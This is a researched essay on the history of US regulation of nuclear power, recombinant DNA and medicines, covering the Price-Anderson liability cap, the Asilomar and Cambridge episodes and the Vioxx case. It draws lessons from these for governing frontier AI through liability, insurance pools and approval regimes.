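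In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary experiments in which they heated a model core nine inches long, let the cooling water escape, and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the emergency coolant from reaching the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break as the original water. A real core was twelve feet long and differed from the model in other ways, so the result did not prove that working reactors were unsafe. The AEC still tried to keep the result from the public, and even from the Joint Committee. At the time, utilities were pressing the agency to license reactors faster, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor.

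The AEC issued interim cooling rules in June 1971, before it had finished studying the problem. The criticism that followed forced it to hold public hearings, which began in early 1972 and lasted 135 days. The hearings exposed disagreements among the agency's experts and led to a few small but important changes in the rules.

Walker and Wellock do not think the AEC ignored safety. Its early rules reflected the best science available, and it never promised that accidents would not happen. Overwork and honest uncertainty explain many of its weaker decisions, but they do not explain why it moved money from safety research to breeder reactors or withheld a test result from Congress. Those two decisions are the best evidence that promoting nuclear power weakened the AEC's safety work.

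A court did more to check the AEC than its congressional overseers. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to consider these effects in licensing hearings only if somebody raised them. Environmental groups sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court held that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman soon afterwards, chose not to appeal and told the industry that the AEC would no longer fight its political battles. But the judges needed a statute to enforce. Courts had earlier agreed with the AEC that it had no power to act on the hot water that reactors discharged into rivers.

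### The 1974 split

By 1974, Congress was ready to divide the AEC. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) described growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between the AEC's two roles and called its regulatory division "weak and undernourished". In 1969, the AEC spent $239 million on regulating nuclear power and developing civilian reactors, of which $9 million, or 3.8%, went to regulation. That share had risen to 14% by 1974. This is a crude measure, since building experimental reactors will always cost more than reviewing applications. The committee also complained that the regulators had no research staff of their own and depended on the side of the AEC that developed reactors.

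President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, almost nineteen years after the Lagoona Beach application. The act gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and energy research and development to a separate agency. Both opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

A president can restore some of the pressure to promote nuclear power without changing the statute. In May 2025, President Trump ordered sweeping reforms of the NRC and set a policy of quadrupling the country's reactor fleet by 2050. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the NRC "to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development". The NRC has since begun several dozen rule changes, according to *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026). One 339-page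 proposal would relax requirements for control-room staffing and for reporting events that fall short of an emergency. The NRC says it can make these changes without compromising safety, but regulators learn about near misses from reports of minor events.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Reactor builders in the 1950s thought a disaster unlikely but were unwilling to risk their companies. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could buy. General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on a reactor near Chicago unless the government provided additional cover.

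In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, an estimate of the damage an accident could cause. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the estimate for a very bad accident as up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. A 1965 update raised these figures to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion. The 1957 study contained no proper calculation of how likely such an accident was.

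Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in August 1957. Each operator had to buy $60 million of private insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The act capped liability at the total, $560 million, or 8% of the property damage in the AEC's worst case. The AEC had opposed any fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage. Walker and Wellock write that Anderson picked $500 million rather arbitrarily, because he did not want to give the industry a "blank check".

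In 1975, Congress began shifting the government's share of the cover to the industry by adding a second layer, to which every operator of a large reactor must contribute after an accident at any one of them. This pool grew as more reactors opened. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), the two private layers together passed $560 million when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, and the federal guarantee for large reactors effectively ended. The guarantee remains for reactors below 100 megawatts, which keep the 1957 limit.

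The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for large reactors. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If the harm to the public exceeds that, the operators of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if needed. The full amount comes to about $16.3 billion per accident. Operators need pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the pool would take more than six years to pay out in full.

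| Harm to the public | Paid by the site's insurers | Paid by the pool | Left for Congress to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | nothing | nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion ($100 million per reactor) | nothing |
| $100 billion | $500 million | about $15.8 billion ($165.9 million per reactor) | about $83.7 billion |

Victims bear any loss above the cap unless Congress votes to compensate them. Congress has promised to consider doing so, and in 1988 it made "full and prompt compensation" its stated goal, but the Act does not say where the money would come from. The Congressional Research Service compares the scheme with the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation and the damage to the public exceeded $90 billion. Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion.

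In return for the cap on liability, operators must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, so people who live nearby do not have to prove that anyone was careless. They also do not have to work out whether the operator or the maker of a faulty valve was responsible, because the operator takes on all the liability.

The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers were ready to pay by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers advanced living expenses to families who left and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in total, of which Arceneaux and colleagues count $42 million as compensation and $29 million as expenses. The last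 lawsuit ended in 2003. The first layer of insurance covered all of this, so nobody yet knows how well the pool would work. The Act did not cover the cleanup of the plant, which cost about $973 million. The NRC later required operators to insure against cleanup costs as well.

The cap greatly weakens an operator's financial reason to prevent the worst accidents. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $100 million to the public. Without a cap, a utility with $10 billion in assets would value the precaution at $10 million, because it could not pay damages beyond its assets. Under Price-Anderson, insurance pays the first $500 million and the owner of a single reactor then owes at most $165.9 million, so the precaution saves the owner about $166,000 in expected liability. The owner would also lose an expensive plant in an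 accident, and insurers may charge a careless operator more, but most of the pressure to prevent a catastrophe has to come from the regulator.

### Duke Power and Silkwood

In the 1970s, an environmental group, a labour organisation and people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas asked the courts to strike down the liability cap. A federal trial judge agreed in 1977, finding that the cap could leave victims without fair compensation and that it encouraged carelessness. The Supreme Court reversed in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It treated the cap as an ordinary economic choice for Congress, which judges would overturn only if it was arbitrary or irrational. The Court reasoned that without a cap, victims might win larger judgments against a bankrupt utility and collect less. It also rejected the concern about carelessness, because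 licensing remained as rigorous as before and the utility would itself suffer heavily in an accident. The utility would indeed suffer, but the Court was relying on a licensing system that Congress had rebuilt only four years earlier because it did not trust the old one.

In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether a jury could punish a company that federal regulators had largely cleared. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst, worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma. In November 1974, tests found plutonium on her body and in her apartment. She died in a car crash the same month, and her father sued for the contamination. The jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Yet federal investigators had found only one violation in the incident, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples.

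Kerr-McGee argued that federal law left no room for a state jury to punish it. The argument had some force, because the Supreme Court had held a year earlier that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. But the Court ruled by five votes to four that federal law did not displace the punitive award. The majority reasoned that Congress had assumed when it passed Price-Anderson that people hurt by radiation could still sue under state law, and that Congress could resolve any tension between such suits and exclusive federal regulation. The dissenters replied that a jury which punishes a company for unsafe conduct is regulating safety. The company never paid the $10 million, because a lower court ordered a new trial on other grounds and the case settled in 1986 for $1.38 million.

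In 1988, Congress barred punitive damages in some cases under Price-Anderson. Arceneaux and colleagues find it unclear whether the bar covers every company with a federal indemnity agreement or only accidents for which the government would have to pay.

### Was the later regulation too strict?

The split did not produce the industry its sponsors expected. The Senate committee repeated a forecast of 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but only 94 were operating in 2020. Weil, a law professor who wants AI governed mainly through lawsuits, writes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that the rules that followed the 1974 Act "almost entirely stifled nuclear energy development".

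The safety record supports part of this complaint. Hannah Ritchie's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (2020), published by Our World in Data, puts deaths from accidents and air pollution at about 24.6 per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 2.8 from gas and 0.03 from nuclear power, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces nearly 8 terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, a coal plant replacing it would kill about 190 people a year. The coal figure comes from European plants and would be lower for a modern plant with good filters, but still far higher than the nuclear figure. An agency that takes the blame for reactor accidents but not for deaths from coal smoke has little reason to consider this difference.

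Regulators also tightened some rules without much evidence of danger. In 1968, most plants released less than 3% of the radioactive liquid that the AEC allowed. Two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory then claimed that the permitted dose would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received it, and later raised the figure to 32,000. Most radiation specialists thought these estimates were far too high. But in 1971, the AEC proposed to cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100, partly to reassure the public.

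In mid-2026, the NRC proposed to abolish a rule that plants must keep radiation exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. Supporters of the change said that the rule was subjective and had led to excessive precautions (Frazin, 2026, *US moves to eliminate longtime radiation safety principle for nuclear power*). The rule's defenders say that it makes plants take every reasonable step to protect workers and neighbours.

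The cost figures fit Weil's explanation less well. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that construction costs rose from $600–900 per kilowatt of capacity to $1,800–2,500, in 2010 dollars and without interest, for American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before Three Mile Island. Construction of all these reactors began before the NRC existed. Reactors still unfinished at the time of the accident cost as much as $11,000 per kilowatt, partly because of new safety rules. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, attribute more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising labour, some of which may also have resulted from regulation. Electricity demand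 also grew more slowly after 1973, so utilities would have cancelled some orders under any rules.

Regulated nuclear power causes very few deaths per terawatt-hour, but this death rate cannot show how many of the rules were needed, because it comes from reactors that operated under strict rules.

### Price-Anderson as a model for AI

Van der Merwe and colleagues mention Price-Anderson once, as an example of a legislature replacing ordinary tort law with a special scheme for one industry. Weil takes them to be suggesting it as a possible model for AI and objects, but they are warier of protecting developers than his reading implies. They think a broad exemption from liability would be a mistake, and warn that even one limited to companies that follow approved standards could discourage those companies from doing better than the standards require. They are more sympathetic to compulsory insurance,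 though they note that insurers usually want a cap.

Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. If liability is also meant to make companies careful, a cap removes that incentive where the danger is greatest. Weil argues that this matters less for reactors, because regulators know how to make them safe. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so no regulator could write rules to replace the lost incentive, short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability.

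This describes nuclear power today better than nuclear power in 1957. When Congress passed the Act, the AEC was judging reactors case by case because it did not know enough to write general standards. Its task force did not conclude that containment might fail until ten years later, and the cooling tests came three years after that. Congress capped liability before anyone knew what the safety rules should be, and it left the job of working them out to an agency that wanted the reactors built. Weil's conclusion still holds, because this history shows that the sponsors of a cap may know very little about the risks they are excusing.

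Part of the case for a liability cap is also weaker for AI. Utilities refused to go ahead without protection from liability, which still worries investors in reactors. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (nuclear-news, July 2026) reported that Japanese lenders' fear of paying for an American meltdown was holding up the project. Frontier developers have built and released their models without any such protection.

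The pool might be more useful for AI than the cap. Five developers could match the reactor operators' $15 billion by promising $3 billion each, and each would then have a reason to care about the others' safety. But a pool can pay only if its members stay in business. Japan shut down its other reactors after Fukushima, and a government that had just suffered an AI catastrophe might shut down every developer's models, cutting off the income meant to compensate victims. A legislature could avoid part of this problem by making developers pay into the fund in advance. It would also have to decide how victims could prove their claims, since the source of a stolen password may be harder to trace than the source of a radioactive release.

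## Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1986: governing a risk with no victims yet

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of genetic material from different organisms. In 1972, researchers in California isolated an enzyme that cut DNA to leave "sticky" ends, which would attach to any other DNA cut the same way. They could then put the joined piece into a bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli*, which copied it as it multiplied. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, and nobody knew what would happen if an altered strain escaped.

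Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was among the first to postpone recombinant DNA work. In 1971, his group was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. After a microbiologist at another laboratory telephoned to object, Berg postponed the step that would have put the hybrid into *E. coli*. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives this account. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981.

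### The moratorium

In June 1973, scientists at a research conference heard that two colleagues had joined genes from different sources and grown them in *E. coli*, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The letter also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year. Its signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

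The moratorium had no legal force, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed. Scientists probably found it easier to comply because it covered only two kinds of experiment and they expected to review it within months.

### The Asilomar conference

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the final list of participants. The scientists spent most of the first three days on technical talks, in which the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner promoted "biological containment", the use of organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

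Roger Dworkin, a law professor, was one of four lawyers at the conference. In *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, Dworkin (1978) recalls that the organisers ignored questions about public policy, or ruled them out of order, until the third evening. Three of the lawyers then had twenty minutes each to speak. Dworkin told the scientists that they might be liable if their work injured anyone. Any lawyer would have found this obvious, but it shocked the scientists. The organisers spent most of that night drafting the conference statement, and several of them told him that the legal discussion had greatly influenced it. The prospect of lawsuits therefore affected the safety rules before anyone had been hurt.

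On the last morning, participants received a 2,500-word draft statement at 8.30 and had to finish by noon. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the organisers were railroading the group, but only four or five people voted against the statement. The statement ended the moratorium and set out safeguards for the experiments that could resume. A new NIH advisory committee adopted it the next day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

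Dworkin thought the Asilomar conference was a poor model for governing science. He agreed with its admirers that the scientists had noticed a danger early and interrupted their own work because of it, and added that the organisers had invited their opponents and the press and probably gained nothing by it. But scientists outnumbered policy experts by about 35 to one and were setting the rules for their own research. Nobody raised the possibility of not doing the research at all. The agenda concentrated on laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Science for the People, a group of scientists critical of the research, wrote to the conference that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely by themselves, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

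The organisers had a reasonable excuse for the narrow agenda, since they had only three and a half days and could hardly have settled weapons policy as well. Even the historian Sheldon Krimsky, who criticised the choice of participants and the limits on debate, conceded that the organisers might have lost control of the issues if the process had been more open.

The guest list is harder to defend, because the guests knew more about genes than about disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal epidemics, asked the scientists who wrote the most detailed safety proposal which of them had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted they probably had too little experience. Their report considered how unlikely it was that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, would become dangerous, but the participants moved too fast to absorb the point. Scientists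 dismissed that danger only after a 1977 meeting at Falmouth. More experts on infection might have settled the matter sooner, so the narrow choice of guests may have deprived the conference of technical knowledge as well as public trust.

### Guidelines backed by grants

NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976, three years after the conference that first raised the alarm. By comparison, Congress took 36 years after the first deadly steamboat explosion to pass a boiler law that worked. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 (the least strict) to P4 (the strictest), and a level of biological containment. Each institution also had to set up a biohazards committee.

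NIH could punish violations by withholding research money, but it had no such power over private companies. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that other federal funding agencies adopted the guidelines and that most companies chose to follow them.

Like the Atomic Energy Commission, NIH regulated work that it also promoted. But the Commission had hidden its advisers' doubts, while the biologists had published their own in *Science*. NIH also kept the main restrictions until the end of 1978, after evidence suggested that the research was less dangerous than feared.

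Frontier AI developers would be harder to restrain in this way. They raise money from investors and customers, so a government cannot stop them by cancelling a grant. A biologist who paused might lose credit for a discovery, but a company that pauses may lose its market to a rival. Scientists also had to publish their methods to get credit, which made it difficult to benefit from breaking the moratorium, whereas a company can train a model in private and sell access to it without revealing how it works. Berg's committee could define a forbidden experiment by its ingredients, but an AI developer may learn what a model can do only after training it. An agreement among AI researchers would therefore need their employers' consent and some way for outsiders to check compliance.

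### The Cambridge review board

In 1976, Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its biologists objected. The city council opened hearings on the day that NIH released its guidelines. Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory, and councillors asked scientists whether the risk was zero. In July, the council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by three months.

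The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint an Experimentation Review Board. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) said the board would include no geneticists because scientists disagreed about the danger and it would be hard to find one who had not already taken a side. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals.

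He appointed nine residents instead:

- the city's health commissioner, who was a doctor
- a doctor specialising in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse
- a structural engineer
- a businessman and former mayor, Daniel Hayes
- a former city councillor
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- Krimsky, who then taught urban and environmental policy at Tufts University

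According to the local newspaper Cambridge Day, the board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. Unlike a jury, it could also look for evidence itself, because Sullivan let it hire scientific consultants, with his approval, and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for laboratory plans and reports from their biohazards committees.

The board reported on 21 December 1976, four and a half months after Sullivan named its members. According to the newspaper article *One city's concern*, it concluded that nobody properly knew the risks or the advantages of the research. It recommended allowing P3 experiments under the NIH guidelines, with further precautions. Laboratories would have to train their staff, test altered bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether the bacteria survived in workers' intestines. Every P3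 experiment would also have to use a weakened strain that rarely survived outside the laboratory. Hayes, by then the chairman, said the board wanted this rule in case NIH moved some experiments from P4 down to P3.

Dalton found in *DNA, Eventually* that both sides admired the report. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, though he thought the new safeguards were strict enough for P4 experiments.

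Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed, and he then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's plan on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered every such experiment in the city, including any by private companies. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories. The city prohibited experiments that needed more protection than P3 and the weakened strain provided, but it could not control experiments outside its borders. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Councillor Barbara Ackerman said scientists would otherwise do the work "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

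The board is good evidence that people outside a field can judge a technical risk if they have time and can question experts. Its members understood the federal rules well enough to notice how a later revision might weaken them. But they were not a random sample of the public, since they included two doctors, a nurse and an engineer. Cambridge Day reports that the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument. That advantage could matter more in a dispute with a large company.

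Recombinant DNA has caused no known public health crisis anywhere, including places with looser rules, so the later safety record is little evidence of whether the board judged well. But the local rules did not drive the industry away. The genetic engineering company Biogen opened its first US facility in Cambridge in 1983, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there.

*A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate, describes how Asilomar came to stand for self-regulation by scientists and Cambridge for public participation. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, since the Cambridge board based its rules on guidelines that grew out of Asilomar.

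### Why Congress passed no law

In early 1977, many researchers urged Congress to set uniform national rules for universities and industry, according to Fields in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. They liked Senator Edward Kennedy's bill much less. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that it would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. Six of the commission's eleven members would have been non-biologists. Researchers also feared that federal legislation would leave states and cities free to impose stricter limits or ban the work.

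Meanwhile, the evidence of danger was weakening. The science reporter Walter Sullivan found in *Legislative the Laboratories* that several of the scientists who had first raised the alarm now considered the research safe and were campaigning against Kennedy's bill. Kennedy withdrew his support for the bill that September.

Harvard lobbied the House of Representatives for a clause that would override local rules such as those in Cambridge. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the university backed a bill by Representative Paul Rogers until an amendment softened the bill's language on federal standards. Representative Harley Staggers then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill.

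Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills, and none became law. Almost all of the bills would have made the NIH guidelines the safety standards, and few people disputed those standards. They argued mainly about who would enforce them and whether local governments could set stricter rules. Once the danger looked smaller, Congress had little reason to settle those arguments.

This was partly capture and partly persuasion. Asking a regulated university's lobbyist to write the law is a clear sign of capture, but the scientists' new evidence was sound. In 1981, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the early fears mostly unfounded, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*. The failure still left private companies free to ignore the NIH guidelines.

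### *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*

By 1983, researchers wanted to test altered organisms outdoors. A University of California team had removed a gene from a common plant bacterium so that it no longer helped frost to form, and planned to spray the bacteria on potato plants. NIH approved the experiment. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group led by Jeremy Rifkin, sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, the statute under which the Atomic Energy Commission had lost the Calvert Cliffs case.

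The foundation argued that NIH had approved the release without properly considering its environmental effects, so it did not have to show that the bacteria had injured anyone. A trial judge blocked the experiment in 1984, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that order on 27 February 1985. The court ruled that NIH had not adequately assessed whether it needed to prepare an environmental impact statement, according to ELR's summary, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985).

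The judges required the agency to examine the risk before anyone took it, without finding that the bacteria were dangerous. An ordinary damages suit cannot do this. However, the Act applies only to federal agencies. The foundation could sue because NIH had approved the test. People who sue an AI developer before its model has harmed anyone must find another legal basis. An agency can also win such a case by following the procedure. In March 1986, another court upheld an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permit for a test of altered bacteria, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986).

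### The Coordinated Framework

In June 1986, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It divided regulation among existing agencies under existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration regulated foods and medicines, the Department of Agriculture regulated crops and animal vaccines, and the EPA regulated pesticides and many other uses of microbes. NIH continued to oversee the research it funded. The agencies would judge a product mainly by its characteristics and intended use, whether or not its makers had used recombinant DNA.

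This gave companies a clearer idea of which binding rules applied to them, and the White House did not have to wait for Congress. But the old laws suited some of the new products poorly. The EPA had to treat certain living microbes as "chemical substances", and the Department of Agriculture's authority over an altered plant depended on whether it might be a plant pest. Frontier AI would be even harder to divide by product, because a single model has many uses.

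Five of the agencies sat on a committee to coordinate their work, but by February 1990 the EPA was refusing to attend until the committee was reformed.

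## Medicines: approval before sale, with lawsuits after it

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve it. Patients injured by an approved drug can usually still sue. Congress built the approval system in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each after a disaster.

### Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell and began shipping it in early September. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that nobody tested whether the mixture was poisonous, and that no law required a test. Medical journals had already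 linked diethylene glycol to kidney failure.

The medicine killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Doctors in Tulsa alerted the American Medical Association, and the FDA heard of the deaths from a New York physician on 14 October. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists then searched sales slips, questioned salesmen and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The rest had caused all the deaths. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol, and the sale would have been legal if the label had said "solution".

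The families sued. WorldHistory.us' *Origin of U.S. Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* quotes a *Time* report that they had collected more than $150,000 by October 1938, roughly $1,400 per death. Massengill had not run a simple animal test, despite the prospect of such claims.

A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, eight months after the poisonings. Companies now had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but they could go ahead if the agency did not object within 60 days.

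### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought companies overcharged patients and misled them with advertising. Meanwhile, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because the safety evidence was mostly anecdotal.

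Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* counts 17 affected births in the United States. These happened despite Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug, because the company had already sent it to 1,200 doctors without the agency's knowledge. About 20,000 Americans took it in what was nominally a clinical trial.

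Kefauver added safety provisions drafted by the FDA to his bill, and both houses passed it unanimously. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962, three years after the hearings began. The amendments ended automatic approval, so no new drug could go on sale until the FDA approved it. Companies had to show the FDA their animal results and their plans before testing a drug on people. They also had to obtain patients' informed consent, prove in controlled studies that the drug worked, and report serious side effects after approval.

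The controls on human testing closed the gap through which thalidomide had reached American patients. The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with the disaster, since thalidomide's problem was safety. Critics later blamed that requirement for much of the system's cost.

Approval also offsets the temptation that lawsuits create to leave a danger uninvestigated. Under the 1962 rules, a company cannot sell a drug without evidence. It pays for animal tests and then for trials on larger and larger groups of patients, and the FDA's scientists look for weaknesses in the results. The agency does not need to discover the risks by itself, which eases the shortage of expertise that Scherer worried about. But it depends on the company to run honest trials and hand over the results.

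### What approval costs

The best-known case against the amendments is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), it found that the amendments halved the number of new drugs, doubled the cost of developing one, and did not reduce the share that were ineffective. Peltzman put the net cost at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

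New drugs did become rarer. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, count 233 new chemical compounds introduced as drugs in the United States between 1957 and 1961, and only 76 between 1967 and 1971. Peltzman had used the relationship between demand and new drugs before 1962 to predict the later numbers, and attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. Grabowski and colleagues object that other things changed too. Thalidomide made doctors and companies more cautious, better science made safety tests more expensive, and researchers may have already found the easiest drugs.

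They used Britain to separate these causes. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British fall reflects every cause except the American amendments, the amendments roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. More detailed estimates found that they multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for over a third of its total rise. The comparison has only two years of British data from before 1962, but it supports much of Peltzman's claim.

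The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, but Grabowski and colleagues found that most academic lists of important drugs showed a decline. Peltzman's evidence from medical experts suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before 1962 and after, so the 1962 law could not have blocked many useless ones.

Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, concludes that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought "unprecedented net benefits" to health and the economy. Mulligan also argues that a full accounting must include the unsafe or useless treatments people use while waiting for an approved one. Like the nuclear regulator, the FDA is blamed for the accidents it allows but rarely for the deaths its caution causes.

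### Vioxx

Even a careful trial can miss a dangerous side effect. If a side effect affects a fraction r of patients, the chance of seeing no cases in a trial of n patients is (1 − r)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. If 20 million people then take the drug, it could still injure up to about 20,000 of them. Heart attacks caused by a drug are even harder to detect, because many patients would have had one anyway.

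The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. In 2000, a Merck trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients found roughly four times as many heart attacks among those who took Vioxx as among those who took naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right. The FDA could not dictate a new label, so it negotiated with Merck over a warning until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients on Vioxx.

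By then, about 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, told the Senate that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. He had roughly projected trial results onto the whole country, but even a tenth of his estimate would far exceed the toll of sulfanilamide.

Clinical trials revealed the danger of Vioxx, and lawsuits exposed how Merck had handled the evidence. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) draws on company documents that plaintiffs obtained in discovery. In April 2001, Merck's internal analysis of two trials counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on a placebo. Three months later, Merck sent the FDA an analysis that left out many deaths that occurred after patients had stopped taking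 the drug. This made the difference look much smaller, with 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on a placebo. Merck denied misleading the agency.

In November 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of about 27,000 lawsuits over Vioxx, without admitting fault. It had won most of the cases that reached a jury. The settlement equaled about two years of the drug's sales at their 2003 level, large enough for other companies to notice. That same year, Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and new safety studies after approval.

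### Should approval block lawsuits?

A company whose product has FDA approval can argue that a jury should not second-guess the agency. The Supreme Court accepted this argument for some medical devices in 2008 and rejected it for drug labels a year later.

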